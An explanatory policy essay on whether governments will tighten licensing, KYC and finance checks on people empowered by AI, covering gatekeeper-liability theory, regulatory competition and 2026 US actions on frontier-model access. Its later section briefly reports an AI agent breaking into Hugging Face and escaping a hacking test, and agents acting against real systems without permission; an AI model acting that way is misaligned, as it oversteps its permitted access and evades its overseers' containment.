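# Will governments tighten licensing, identity and finance checks against people empowered by AI, and can they?

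## What are the gates, and what does AI change about them?

Governments control much of economic and professional life through gates. A gate is a checkpoint that a person or firm must pass before doing something, such as opening a bank account, forming a company, practising medicine or using a restricted AI model. The body that operates the gate is the gatekeeper. Some gatekeepers are public offices, like a company registry or a medical board, but many are private firms acting under a legal duty, and banks are the standard case. The term "gatekeeper" originated outside law. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) traces it to Kurt Lewin, who in 1947 applied it to the wife or mother who decided which foods reached the dinner table.

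AI has brought a new kind of applicant to these gates. One person or a small group can now use AI to write software, draft contracts, keep accounts and answer customers, work that used to take an organisation with paid staff. Such a person, group or small firm is an AI-empowered actor. Most of them want to run an ordinary business, but some will want to commit fraud or break into computer systems, and gates are among the few places where anyone checks them before they begin. It is open to dispute whether governments will tighten the gates in response, whether they can, and who would gain if they did.

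Gates come in three kinds, though one counter often houses more than one of them:

- **Licensing gates.** The law forbids an activity until an authority has approved it, and the authority judges competence, purpose or risk. A surgeon's licence belongs here, and so does an export licence, which is government permission to supply controlled goods or technology to foreign users.
- **Identity gates.** The gatekeeper establishes who the applicant is. For a company this can mean finding the beneficial owner, the human being who in the end owns or controls it.
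- **Finance gates.** These control access to accounts, payments and credit. Anti-money-laundering rules (AML) make banks and similar firms identify customers, watch transactions and report suspicious ones.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks link identity to finance. A firm must establish who its customer is and whether the customer poses a risk. Banks developed these checks, which have since become a model for other industries. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed extending them to companies that rent out computing power.

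### A small firm at four gates

Imagine two people in the United States who start a business testing other companies' software for security holes. AI does most of the work. It reads the client's code, tries attacks the client has authorised, and drafts the report.

They begin by registering a company with a state government. The filing office generally checks that the name is free, the form complete and the fee paid. It acts under state company law, which in most states does not oblige it to find out who the owners really are. (Practice differs by country. Britain's registry, Companies House, now requires directors to verify their identity.)

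The bank requires much more information. Under federal law it must collect and verify the founders' names, addresses, dates of birth and identification numbers, and assess what the business does and how risky it is. It must then monitor the account and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. The bank decides whether to open the account without any official taking part, but the government can fine it for a bad decision, so a compliance officer may well hesitate over two founders with no employees who sell authorized break-ins.

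Next the founders need compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Few AI developers can afford their own data centres, so most rent. A cloud provider will check that the customer can pay and accepts its terms of use, largely to protect itself. When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, American cloud providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before giving access to advanced AI compute. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that covers one part of this market. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier of advanced chips now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use them to give companies from China or other restricted countries remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The export rules use this unit to measure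 chip power. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 750 of them, far more than two people would need to test software.

The rule may still affect them. Chip suppliers must ask foreign data centres whether any of their customers come from the restricted countries. If a data centre will not provide the information, the US government presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). So if the founders rent from a cheap data centre in Malaysia, they can expect to be asked who owns their company. The Commerce Department had already taken a similar approach in a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, which made certain chip exports to China conditional on the recipient running "rigorous" KYC procedures against unauthorised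 remote users.

Last, the founders apply to the developer for a model that will help with attacks, since the ordinary versions refuse much of what a security tester does. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, weighs identity, risk and intended use, and requires separate approval and stronger verification for the tier that covers authorised break-in tests. Companies set these rules, but the government can also limit who gets access. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the White House's request and disclosed the partners' participation to the government. OpenAI's rival Anthropic was then under an export control order. The Indian Express' *Anthropic resumes limited Mythos 5 rollout after US eases restrictions* reports that the government cleared more than 100 organisations to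 use the company's strongest cybersecurity model but kept the licence requirement for everyone else.

Public officials staff only one of the four gates, the company registry, and it checks the least. Private firms do the checking at the other three. The legal basis for their checks weakens from detailed statute at the bank to company policy and a White House request at the AI developer.

### Why states hand the checking to private firms

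The most obvious reason is that a bank sees money move and a government mostly does not. Laidlaw argues more generally that a third party may have better resources, information or authority than the state for regulating a given kind of conduct, and that it usually does not profit from the misconduct it could prevent. Compute providers, for example, bill by the chip-hour, so they already know how much each customer uses. Egan and Heim point out that providers can also cut a customer off at any moment, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on compute providers as intermediaries for regulators, adds that providers largely already have the non-confidential information that can show whether a customer is training a large model or only running one.

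The theory behind this arrangement comes from *Gatekeepers*, in which the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should punish people who neither commit misconduct nor chiefly benefit from it but could have stopped it. Under what he called gatekeeper liability, the state penalises private parties who could disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation but fail to do so. This turns a wrongdoer's associates and business contacts into "de facto cops on the beat". Kraakman had in mind people such as the accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

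Kraakman did not think that this would always work. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes his four conditions, which in slightly plainer words are these:

1. There is serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter.
2. Private gatekeepers have no incentive, or too little, to stop it of their own accord.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
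4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Banks meet the conditions on deterrence and incentives fairly well. A fraudster behind a foreign shell company has little fear of prison, and a launderer's deposits earn the bank as much as anyone's, so without a legal duty the bank would have reason not to look for laundering. The reliability condition is harder to meet, because a criminal needs only one lax bank, and a duty that binds some banks but not others mainly moves criminal business to the exempt ones. AI developers fit the conditions less well. A developer whose model helps in a notorious attack suffers for it, which gives it some incentive to screen customers voluntarily, and by Kraakman's reasoning that weakens the case for requiring it to. It is unclear whether the incentive is large enough, since each refusal also loses a sale.

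How much a state can demand of a gatekeeper also depends on how well the gatekeeper knows its customers. Zittrain summarises three gatekeeper roles that Kraakman distinguished. A whistleblower alerts the authorities. A bouncer refuses to deal with people who fail a simple test. A chaperone has a deep, continuing relationship with clients and can monitor and influence what they do. Banks do some of all three, whereas a company that rents chips to strangers by the hour can hardly be more than a bouncer.

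There are serious objections to the whole approach. Tuch's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that such liability only supplements the punishment of wrongdoers, and is justified only if the two together deter wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives. He thinks this depends on so many conditions that it is difficult, if not impossible, to establish. Kraakman himself recognised the cost to innocent third parties, who would include our two founders if the bank turned them down for looking odd. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* accepts that enlisting firms is a promising tool for regulators short of resources, but warns that a badly designed scheme creates a large area of unaccountable authority. A private firm that closes an account often doesn't have to give reasons or face an appeal, as a state agency that refuses a licence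 normally does.

### Cheap paper and expertise on demand

AI puts two new pressures on this system. The first is that applications and convincing documents now take little effort to produce. Gatekeepers have always relied, mostly without acknowledging it, on the effort of applying. A business plan, a set of accounts, references and a website with some history all took time, and forging them took skill, so a gatekeeper could infer something about an applicant simply from having received them. A language model can write the whole file in minutes, then write it again under another name. Honest applicants use the same tools, so gatekeepers receive more applications even if nobody lies, and an applicant who can easily retry is more likely to get through by mistake. This makes it harder to meet Kraakman's condition that detection be possible at reasonable cost, because a gatekeeper that can no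 longer trust documents has to pay for a better check, such as a live interview or a query to a government database, or accept more mistakes.

The other pressure is that AI now supplies on demand expertise that people once had to hire. This matters for enforcement because hired experts can refuse. Someone planning an elaborate fraud used to need an accountant and probably a lawyer, either of whom might have asked questions, walked away or called the police. Kraakman built his theory on these professionals. If an AI model drafts the contracts and structures the accounts, they never see the scheme. The law still requires a professional for some tasks, such as prescriptions and audits, but much specialist help never required a licensed signature, and there the informal check disappears. The AI developer can take over part of the role by building refusals into the model, which makes the developer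 a gatekeeper for many professions at once.

Something similar happened with copyright. Zittrain recounts that before computer networks, infringing it on a mass scale required a business, because copying and distribution took heavy investment. The internet removed that obstacle, and large-scale infringement came to consist of many small favours among friends and strangers. Pursuing individuals became less effective, so regulators looked for intermediaries such as internet service providers.

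When other obstacles fall, the remaining gates matter more. Suppose a hundred people want to run a certain kind of fraud, but only ten can assemble the staff and skill. A gate that turns away half of those who reach it stops five and lets five through. If AI raises the number who can assemble the means to eighty, the same gate stops forty and lets forty through, eight times as many in each case. A check that once seemed adequate can then seem both essential and inadequate. This assumes the gate still catches half, which may not hold if forgery is cheap. AI also increases the number of legitimate founders, each of whom would spend more time and money on a stricter check.

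Some of the three kinds of gate gain more from AI than others. An AI model can supply knowledge and labour, but it cannot on its own confer a legal identity, a bank account or an official permission, so those stay scarce. Access to the model is a weaker point of control. Zittrain saw peer-to-peer file sharing remove the central services that a court could shut down, and expected pressure to shift to the software's developers. Open-weight models raise the same difficulty because their makers publish the parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run them and no provider is left to check the customer. In Kraakman's terms these models are market alternatives, and they make gatekeeping less reliable. AI thus strengthens the case for gatekeeping, since more people can do serious harm and penalties reach fewer of them, but it also makes reliable refusal and affordable detection, two of the things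 gatekeeping depends on, harder to achieve.

### Wanting to tighten and being able to

Wanting tighter gates is different from being able to enforce them. Political will is the readiness of those in power to adopt a rule and accept the consequences of keeping it, such as lost chip sales or complaints from banks. State capacity is the staff, money, skill, information and legal powers a state uses to carry out its rules.

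A government can have the will to tighten a check without the ability to do it, or the reverse. In 1997 the US Congress passed the No Electronic Theft Act, which let prosecutors charge people who shared copyrighted works without seeking profit. According to Zittrain, the law could not bring infringement back down to its earlier level without more money or priority for enforcement. Most American states, by contrast, could check the identity documents of company owners, as they already do for people applying for driving licences, but their legislatures have not chosen to require it.

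The remote-access rule of November 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a lack of will from a lack of power. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign that agencies were split over issuing it. The law firm also notes that the bureau had earlier advised that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and had backed a bill in Congress to extend its authority, apparently because it believed it needed one. Meanwhile, Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips appeared free to rent them in Southeast Asia. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* recalls that in 2025 the bureau said it would not enforce restrictions on AI models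 that would limit such services, and that it now maintains that a 2023 rule had banned the practice all along. If the bureau is right about 2023, it had the power for three years and did not use it, but if it needed the statute after all, the government is now willing to act and still lacks the authority.

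## What makes a government tighten a gate or loosen it?

A government with full power over a gate may still leave it unchanged for years. Some explanations of when it acts are domestic, based on who would bear the burden of a rule and what has recently gone wrong. Others are international, based on whether a strict rule drives business abroad or foreign firms and governments end up adopting it.

### Who pays and who benefits

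The American political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that the politics of a rule depend on how its costs and benefits fall. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, sets out the scheme. Costs are concentrated if they land on a small, identifiable group, such as one industry, and diffuse if a great many people each bear a little. The same goes for benefits. This gives four combinations, whose usual names appear in Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001):

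| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated** | Interest-group politics: organised sides fight, strike a bargain and keep trying to reopen it | Entrepreneurial politics: a politician or campaigner rouses the public against an organised opponent |
| **Costs diffuse** | Client politics: an industry quietly obtains a rule that favours it | Majoritarian politics: little organised conflict, so ideology and general opinion matter most |

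Small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups with a little. OpenStax's *Special interest politics* gives the example of a pollution rule that costs ten companies $8 million each and brings 340 million Americans an average benefit of $10. The public gains about $3.4 billion and the companies lose only $80 million, but the companies will lobby much harder because few people would write to a legislator over $10. A rule like this passes when someone turns it into a public cause. Gustavsson explains that legislators then have much to gain from publicity and little reason to compromise, and that they usually attack an "evil" they can blame on a particular company or industry. American car-safety laws passed this way in the 1960s, despite opposition from well-organised businesses.

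A company ownership register, which requires companies to tell the government who their beneficial owners are, belongs mainly in the entrepreneurial cell. The public gains a little from less fraud and tax evasion. The people who hide behind shell companies, and the agents who set these companies up for a fee, have the most to lose. But honest companies have to file the form too, and if they find it a nuisance, the burden becomes diffuse, like the benefits. Opponents can then speak for millions of small businesses, which puts them in a much stronger position than if they spoke only for shell-company agents.

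A licence for frontier models, the most capable of their time, is harder to classify. Only a handful of developers would need one and the whole public would benefit from fewer attacks, so this too looks like entrepreneurial politics, but some of those developers asked for it. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* reports that in May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, echoed him a few days later. If a licence keeps smaller rivals out, incumbents benefit and customers pay higher prices. That is client politics, which the economist George Stigler's theory of capture treats as typical of regulation. Makers of open-weight models, who might be unable to comply with a licence, would probably organise against it, creating interest-group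 politics.

Public arguments will not settle which of these is happening, because Gustavsson notes that industries in client politics defend their protection as ensuring safety and preventing fraud, and sincere advocates of a licence would say the same. It is more informative to see who lobbies over the details, such as the model size at which the duty begins. Wilson did not think that capture explained most regulation. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he considered the theory misguided, sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test it, and developed his own scheme further in the resulting book.

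Gustavsson's main criticism of Wilson concerns whether to measure costs and benefits against having no rule or against the rule already in force. He gives the example of a Swedish debate over whether a marginal tax rate should be 60 or 65 per cent. Compared with no income tax, either rate takes from the few and gives to the many, but the people in the debate see the lower rate as a favour to a few at the majority's expense.

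Loosening a gate reverses how the benefits and harms of tightening it are distributed. A government that weakens an ownership register concentrates the benefit on people who want secrecy and spreads the harm over everyone else. So client politics can undo a rule that entrepreneurial politics passed. Loosening will therefore probably attract less public attention than tightening, and may happen through exemptions and postponed deadlines.

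### Disasters and attention

Wilson's table does little to explain when governments act. Shell companies caused harm for decades in countries that did nothing about them, and then some of those countries acted. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes one explanation for the long quiet periods, published by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones in 1993. They argued that many fields have a "policy monopoly", a stable arrangement that controls how people define an issue and which institutions deal with it, and that policy changes when the monopoly breaks down.

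A focusing event can start the breakdown. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and the political scientist Thomas Birkland later defined it precisely enough to study. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives his definition as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm, to a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time, which leaves officials little chance to manage the news.

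Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most such events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. They can also mobilise interest groups, some of which try to widen the issue while others try to contain it. They are less certain to produce new law. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, credit the Exxon Valdez oil spill with ending a long legislative deadlock and producing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 with changing aviation security worldwide. School shootings in the United States draw enormous attention but do not often change policy, because the subject is bitterly contested and each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem.

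Even when a law passes, it may only send more money to existing programmes. The opportunity for change lasts only about as long as the public and the media stay focused on the disaster and the recovery. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that such opportunities usually come from accumulated experience of the same problem rather than from a single event.

Some kinds of AI harm fit this pattern better than others. A steady rise in AI-assisted identity fraud is what these scholars call an indicator, a statistic that worsens with no single day when everybody notices. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) mentions the 2026 disclosures of AI agents acting without permission against real systems during tests. Those disclosures are closer to focusing events. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect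 governments to act faster on access to powerful models than on everyday fraud, even if fraud costs more.

Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will attract. This is a weakness in the theory, since in hindsight we can nearly always find some disaster that came before a new law. A fair test must also count the disasters that weren't followed by one.

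### Races to the bottom

The idea that competition between governments loosens rules comes from company registration, one of our gates. *Race to the bottom* describes how Delaware tried to copy New Jersey's company law to attract companies, until Woodrow Wilson, then New Jersey's governor, tightened his state's law with seven statutes. Justice Louis Brandeis recognized the idea in a 1933 Supreme Court opinion. In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary revived it to argue for national standards.

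In theory, if a strict rule costs firms money, some will move somewhere laxer and take jobs, fees and tax revenue with them. Governments that expect this will relax their rules first, rivals will respond by relaxing theirs, and standards will fall everywhere.

Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance, and banking and finance, and found that governments compete through regulation only in rare circumstances. Such a race requires both that firms move across borders because of differences in regulation and that governments write their rules to influence those moves. Much more commonly, domestic politics leaves different places with different rules. Where rules do become alike, the cause is more often imitation or a deliberate agreement.

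*Environmental Policy Convergence* (Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer, 2008) tested this on forty environmental measures in 24 industrialised countries between 1970 and 2000. The countries' policies became much more similar. International agreements explained most of the change and communication between governments explained a good deal of it, but regulatory competition did not seem to play a role. For example, limits on the heavy metals that factories discharge into rivers became stricter, even though no international law required them and the theory of competition predicts that governments will loosen such limits because they raise production costs. Hungary, for instance, copied Germany's standards. Holzinger and Sommerer later extended the period to 2005 and found a clear race to the top.

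This evidence casts doubt on a general race to the bottom, but much of it concerns factories, which are expensive to move. A shell company costs little to set up and can register in a place its owner has never visited. The people an ownership check is meant to catch have an unusually strong reason to look for a lax jurisdiction, and a small country that relies partly on registration fees has a reason to keep its rules lax. Both of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conditions therefore seem easier to meet for company registration than for factories.

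### Strict rules that spread

In the opposite case, one government's strict rule spreads to others. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state that led on car emissions standards from the early 1970s. A manufacturer that wants to sell in a large, strict market has to build a cleaner car, and then has less reason to resist the same standard elsewhere. It may even welcome the standard in its home market, where it would burden competitors that don't export. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, an introduction to essays that grew out of Vogel's work, reports that virtually all scholars who have examined the idea of a race to the bottom challenge it, and that Vogel went further by arguing that there is a race towards stringency.

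The evidence that trade spreads strict rules is fairly good for cars. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* presents large-sample evidence consistent with such an effect, using developing countries' exports of cars and parts to countries with tighter emission standards. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, examined firms' overall costs of complying with American states' pollution rules between 1977 and 1994 and found that California played at best a minor role. The two results are compatible because trade spreads rules about products more readily than rules about how firms make them. A carmaker can sell a cleaner car in California, but a factory in Ohio gains no access to the Californian market by cleaning up its chimney.

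In *The Brussels Effect*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) argued that the EU can export its rules through its own legal institutions, without treaties or other governments' cooperation. Companies that want European customers adopt the EU's standard and then find it convenient to apply it everywhere. Five conditions must hold. The EU needs a large market, the capacity to regulate and the will to write strict rules. It must also regulate something that cannot easily leave, such as consumers, because capital can move to a laxer country. And it must be cheaper for a company to behave the same way everywhere than to behave differently in each market (non-divisibility).

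Internet privacy is the best-known example, and even there the effect is partial. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) counted the outside trackers that popular websites contacted when opened from ten countries. The 525 globally popular sites contacted 50.5% fewer trackers on average when opened from the two EU countries, Germany and Spain, than from the rest, so companies were not applying European rules everywhere. Some European practice did spread, as 28% of these sites showed cookie banners in all ten countries. Yu and colleagues call this a moderate Brussels effect, but think EU law works mainly as a "Brussels shield" for people inside the EU.

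Europe's AI Act had spread even less when researchers looked. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentioned the Act in its privacy documents. This is weak evidence, because privacy documents are an odd place to look for the Act's influence. Schwab and her co-authors provide a better test. They read the rules of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU. As of July 2026, none of the other nineteen imposed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models, and only 22% of the relevant provisions across the sample were in binding law.

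The reason may be that companies can comply in one market without complying in others. Schwab and colleagues report an argument that a company can sell the same trained model everywhere and give only European customers the full risk assessments, which costs little because the expensive part, building the model, is already done. They also report the reply that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models may follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a separate model for each market would be costly.

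Identity checks are highly divisible, because a bank or an AI company can require a passport from a customer in Paris but not from one in Dubai. If the argument about divisibility is right, refusals built into a model should spread across borders more easily than know-your-customer rules.

*The Race to the Middle* (2025) argues that American states often converge on mainstream rules because companies ask for rules they already know, compatible rules become more useful as more states adopt them, and a state that stays in the mainstream runs less risk of federal intervention.

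### A game between two states

A small game shows when competition should win. Two states compete for the same business, and each must choose a strict or a lax gate. The numbers show how well a state does, given its own choice and its rival's:

| | Rival strict | Rival lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | 3 | 1 |
| **Lax** | 4 | 2 |

The two states face a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival is strict, a state gets 4 from a lax gate, which attracts business, and 3 from a strict one. If its rival is lax, it gets 2 from a lax gate, which keeps business from leaving, and 1 from a strict one. A lax gate is better for each state whatever the other does, so both choose one and get 2, although each would get 3 if both were strict.

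If a lax gate also causes harm *h* at home, such as fraud against the state's own residents, the payoffs in the lax row fall to 4 − *h* and 2 − *h*. Strictness is then better against a strict rival if 3 > 4 − *h*, and against a lax rival if 1 > 2 − *h*. Both conditions simplify to *h* > 1. So when domestic harm exceeds the business advantage of 1, a state should be strict whatever its rival does, even without a treaty.

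Harm that falls only abroad has no such effect. Suppose each lax gate does harm *e* to the other state and none to its own. Against a lax rival, a state now gets 1 − *e* if it is strict and 2 − *e* if it is lax. Against a strict rival, it still gets 3 if it is strict and 4 if it is lax. Being lax is still better by 1 in both cases, however large *e* is, because a state cannot reduce the harm it suffers by tightening its own gate.

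Many gates let through harm both at home and abroad. Suppose a lax gate does 4 units of total damage, a fifth of it at home. Then *h* is 0.8, which is below 1, so both states stay lax. Each suffers 0.8 from its own gate and 3.2 from its rival's, and ends up with a payoff of −2, when both could have had 3 by tightening.

If the states differ, with *h* at 1.5 in one and 0.5 in the other, the first will be strict and the second lax, and neither will have a reason to change. That resembles the patchwork that Carruthers and Lamoreaux found more often than a race. Their evidence also bears on the advantage of 1, the business that a lax gate attracts or keeps. If firms rarely move, that advantage is close to zero, and even a small domestic harm justifies a strict gate. The California and Brussels effects shrink it too, because a firm that follows the strict rule everywhere gains nothing from a lax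 state.

### What the game leaves out

Governments do not know *h*, least of all for a new technology. Suppose officials think a lax gate has a 20% chance of causing harm of 4 and will otherwise cause none. The expected harm is 0.8, so they leave the gate lax. If a serious incident then leads them to raise their estimate to 40%, the expected harm doubles to 1.6 and they tighten the gate, although the actual danger may not have changed. Much of the effect of focusing events probably comes from changing officials' estimates in this way.

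If governments wait for better information before regulating AI, the industry may become powerful enough to block the rules they choose. Callander (2024), in *Regulating AI*, describes a race between policymakers, who learn about a technology's harms mostly by watching people use it, and an industry that gains political power as it grows. That power depends on the votes the industry can deliver through its workforce, its money, public sympathy and where its supporters live. As a warning, Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American election cycle. He suggests giving an independent agency authority over AI before the industry gains that kind of strength, though he accepts that the industry might capture the agency.

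Lobbying also means that a state does not act as the single player the table assumes. The officials who set the gate feel *h* only where it loses them votes or embarrasses them, and they also hear complaints from firms that would have to pay for a strict gate. Harm spread thinly over the public can total far more than 1 and still count for less than 1 to a minister. Wilson's table helps predict which harms officials will discount.

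The two states also cannot make a deal. If they could agree to be strict and impose a penalty of more than 1 for cheating, strictness would become the better choice for both. Facing the same choice every year can have the same effect without a formal penalty. If each state promises to stay strict until the other cheats and to be lax ever after, a cheat gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year, so cheating leaves a government no better off if it values next year at least half as much as this one. Both solutions depend on noticing the cheating, and a state can keep a strict law on the books while quietly not enforcing it. Holzinger and colleagues point out that the EU has stronger powers to make its members comply than most international institutions do, so a success inside Europe may not carry over to a global agreement on AI.

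### Predictions that the record can test

1. Governments will tighten soon after sudden, visible incidents, and will respond more slowly to harms that build up gradually, even when those cost more. Several major incidents without new rules would count against this, as would a major tightening that followed no incident.
2. Governments will loosen gates quietly, through exemptions, delays and weak enforcement, once attention has moved on. A government that abolishes a check openly and gains votes by it would be evidence that the check's costs were diffuse after all.
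3. Gates that protect a country's own residents will be stricter than gates that mainly protect foreigners. The clearest test is a state that checks the customers of its own banks carefully but lets foreigners form anonymous companies.
4. If rivalry loosens gates, business should actually move towards lax places, and governments should relax their rules in response. Officials' talk of competitiveness is poor evidence by itself, since firms that dislike a rule will say that it drives business abroad whether or not it does.
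5. Safeguards built into AI models will spread beyond the country that requires them, while identity checks will stop at the border unless governments agree on them or copy one another.
6. If a frontier-model licence is client politics, the largest developers will support it and press for terms that smaller rivals cannot meet. If it is entrepreneurial politics, they will resist it, and it will pass only when public alarm outweighs their lobbying.

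## Is the United States starting to license frontier AI models?

No US federal law requires AI developers to get approval before releasing a model. But the government restricted two of Anthropic's models under export law for eighteen days in June 2026. In July, CNBC reported that the White House had begun to decide which organisations could use the strongest cybersecurity models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The administration still rejects licensing, and in March it told Congress not to create an AI regulator.

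Part of the confusion comes from officials using the word "voluntary" for very different arrangements. The government can punish a company for breaking a law, but a company that breaks a voluntary undertaking suffers embarrassment at most. Informal pressure is harder to classify. No rule requires what the official asks for, but the company agrees because the official controls something else it needs.

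### How the White House changed course

The March document was a policy framework that called on Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It favored leaving oversight to existing agencies and industry-led standards.

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model better at hacking than any before it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after that, especially among senior Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks and trying to override state safety laws. The announcement harmed nobody, but it worked as a focusing event because it revealed a danger. Anthropic did not release Mythos generally, and at this stage the companies alone decided who could use such models. Anthropic chose organisations through an initiative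 called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak, for its own cyber model.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the order told agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered" frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The threshold that makes a model "covered" is classified. The order states that the framework authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that refuses access breaks no law.

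Ten days later the government imposed mandatory export controls, which led Anthropic to halt access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 12. The government lifted the controls on June 30 and Anthropic restored access on July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* While the controls were in force, organisations that officials had not cleared needed a licence to use the cyber model. So for part of June the United States licensed a frontier model under laws that Congress wrote to control exports. The order's bar on licensing did not prevent this because it limits only what the new framework authorises, not the government's other powers.

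OpenAI faced no such controls, but it restricted GPT-5.6 that month because the White House asked it to. This informal pressure was probably hard to resist, since OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose the use of its best products for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had already been through another dispute with the government, which banned it from the Pentagon in February, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

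### Gold Eagle and the disputed partner lists

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, an AI clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would now need explicit government approval. CNBC relied on two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies get access to new models. The White House denied this, and an official said that companies take part voluntarily and that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases".

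These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because approving a list of customers is different from approving a release. The official's statement could be accurate even if the White House vets every name. "Voluntary" could also mean only that no statute compels the companies to submit their lists. The evidence for vetting is thin, since it comes from two unnamed people and no official has published a rule or a refusal. The events of June make the vetting more believable, and in December *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) still described approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach.

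The Next Web concludes that if the report is right, the government has acquired "de facto distribution authority over frontier AI" without legislation or a regulator. That seems fair, but its claim that the shift is "structural, not temporary" is less convincing, because an arrangement with no statute behind it can end as quickly as it began. Some people close to the administration already wanted it to end. When a Chinese company released a rival to the American models that same week, David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, warned that the United States could lose the AI race if it bogged itself down with rules.

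For people empowered by AI, the partner lists matter more than most of the rules that Congress is debating, because they determine who may have a model, while a licence determines only whether anyone may have it. The two founders with the security-testing business would have to get onto a list whose criteria nobody has published.

### The Hugging Face breach

Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, during an internal test of hacking ability. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to shut them down, and would have to report incidents to the Department of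 Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. It covers systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". But OpenAI's agent used an unreleased model and escaped from a test. Legislators who draft a bill within days of an incident may know little about how it happened.

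WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the breach when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September. The act would have the federal standards institute write guidelines for tracking AI agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do, which amounts to an identity check for software.

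This fits the prediction that sudden, visible incidents get a quick response, but so far the response has consisted of bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The eleven bills came from a package that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had drafted before the breach. The package's rules for the most powerful models were in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which had not yet had a hearing. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that month that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

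### An accord with deadlines but no penalties

The administration continued to rely on companies' cooperation. By August it had a framework for early access to models, as the June order required, but it did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check what the companies agreed to or whether they are doing it.

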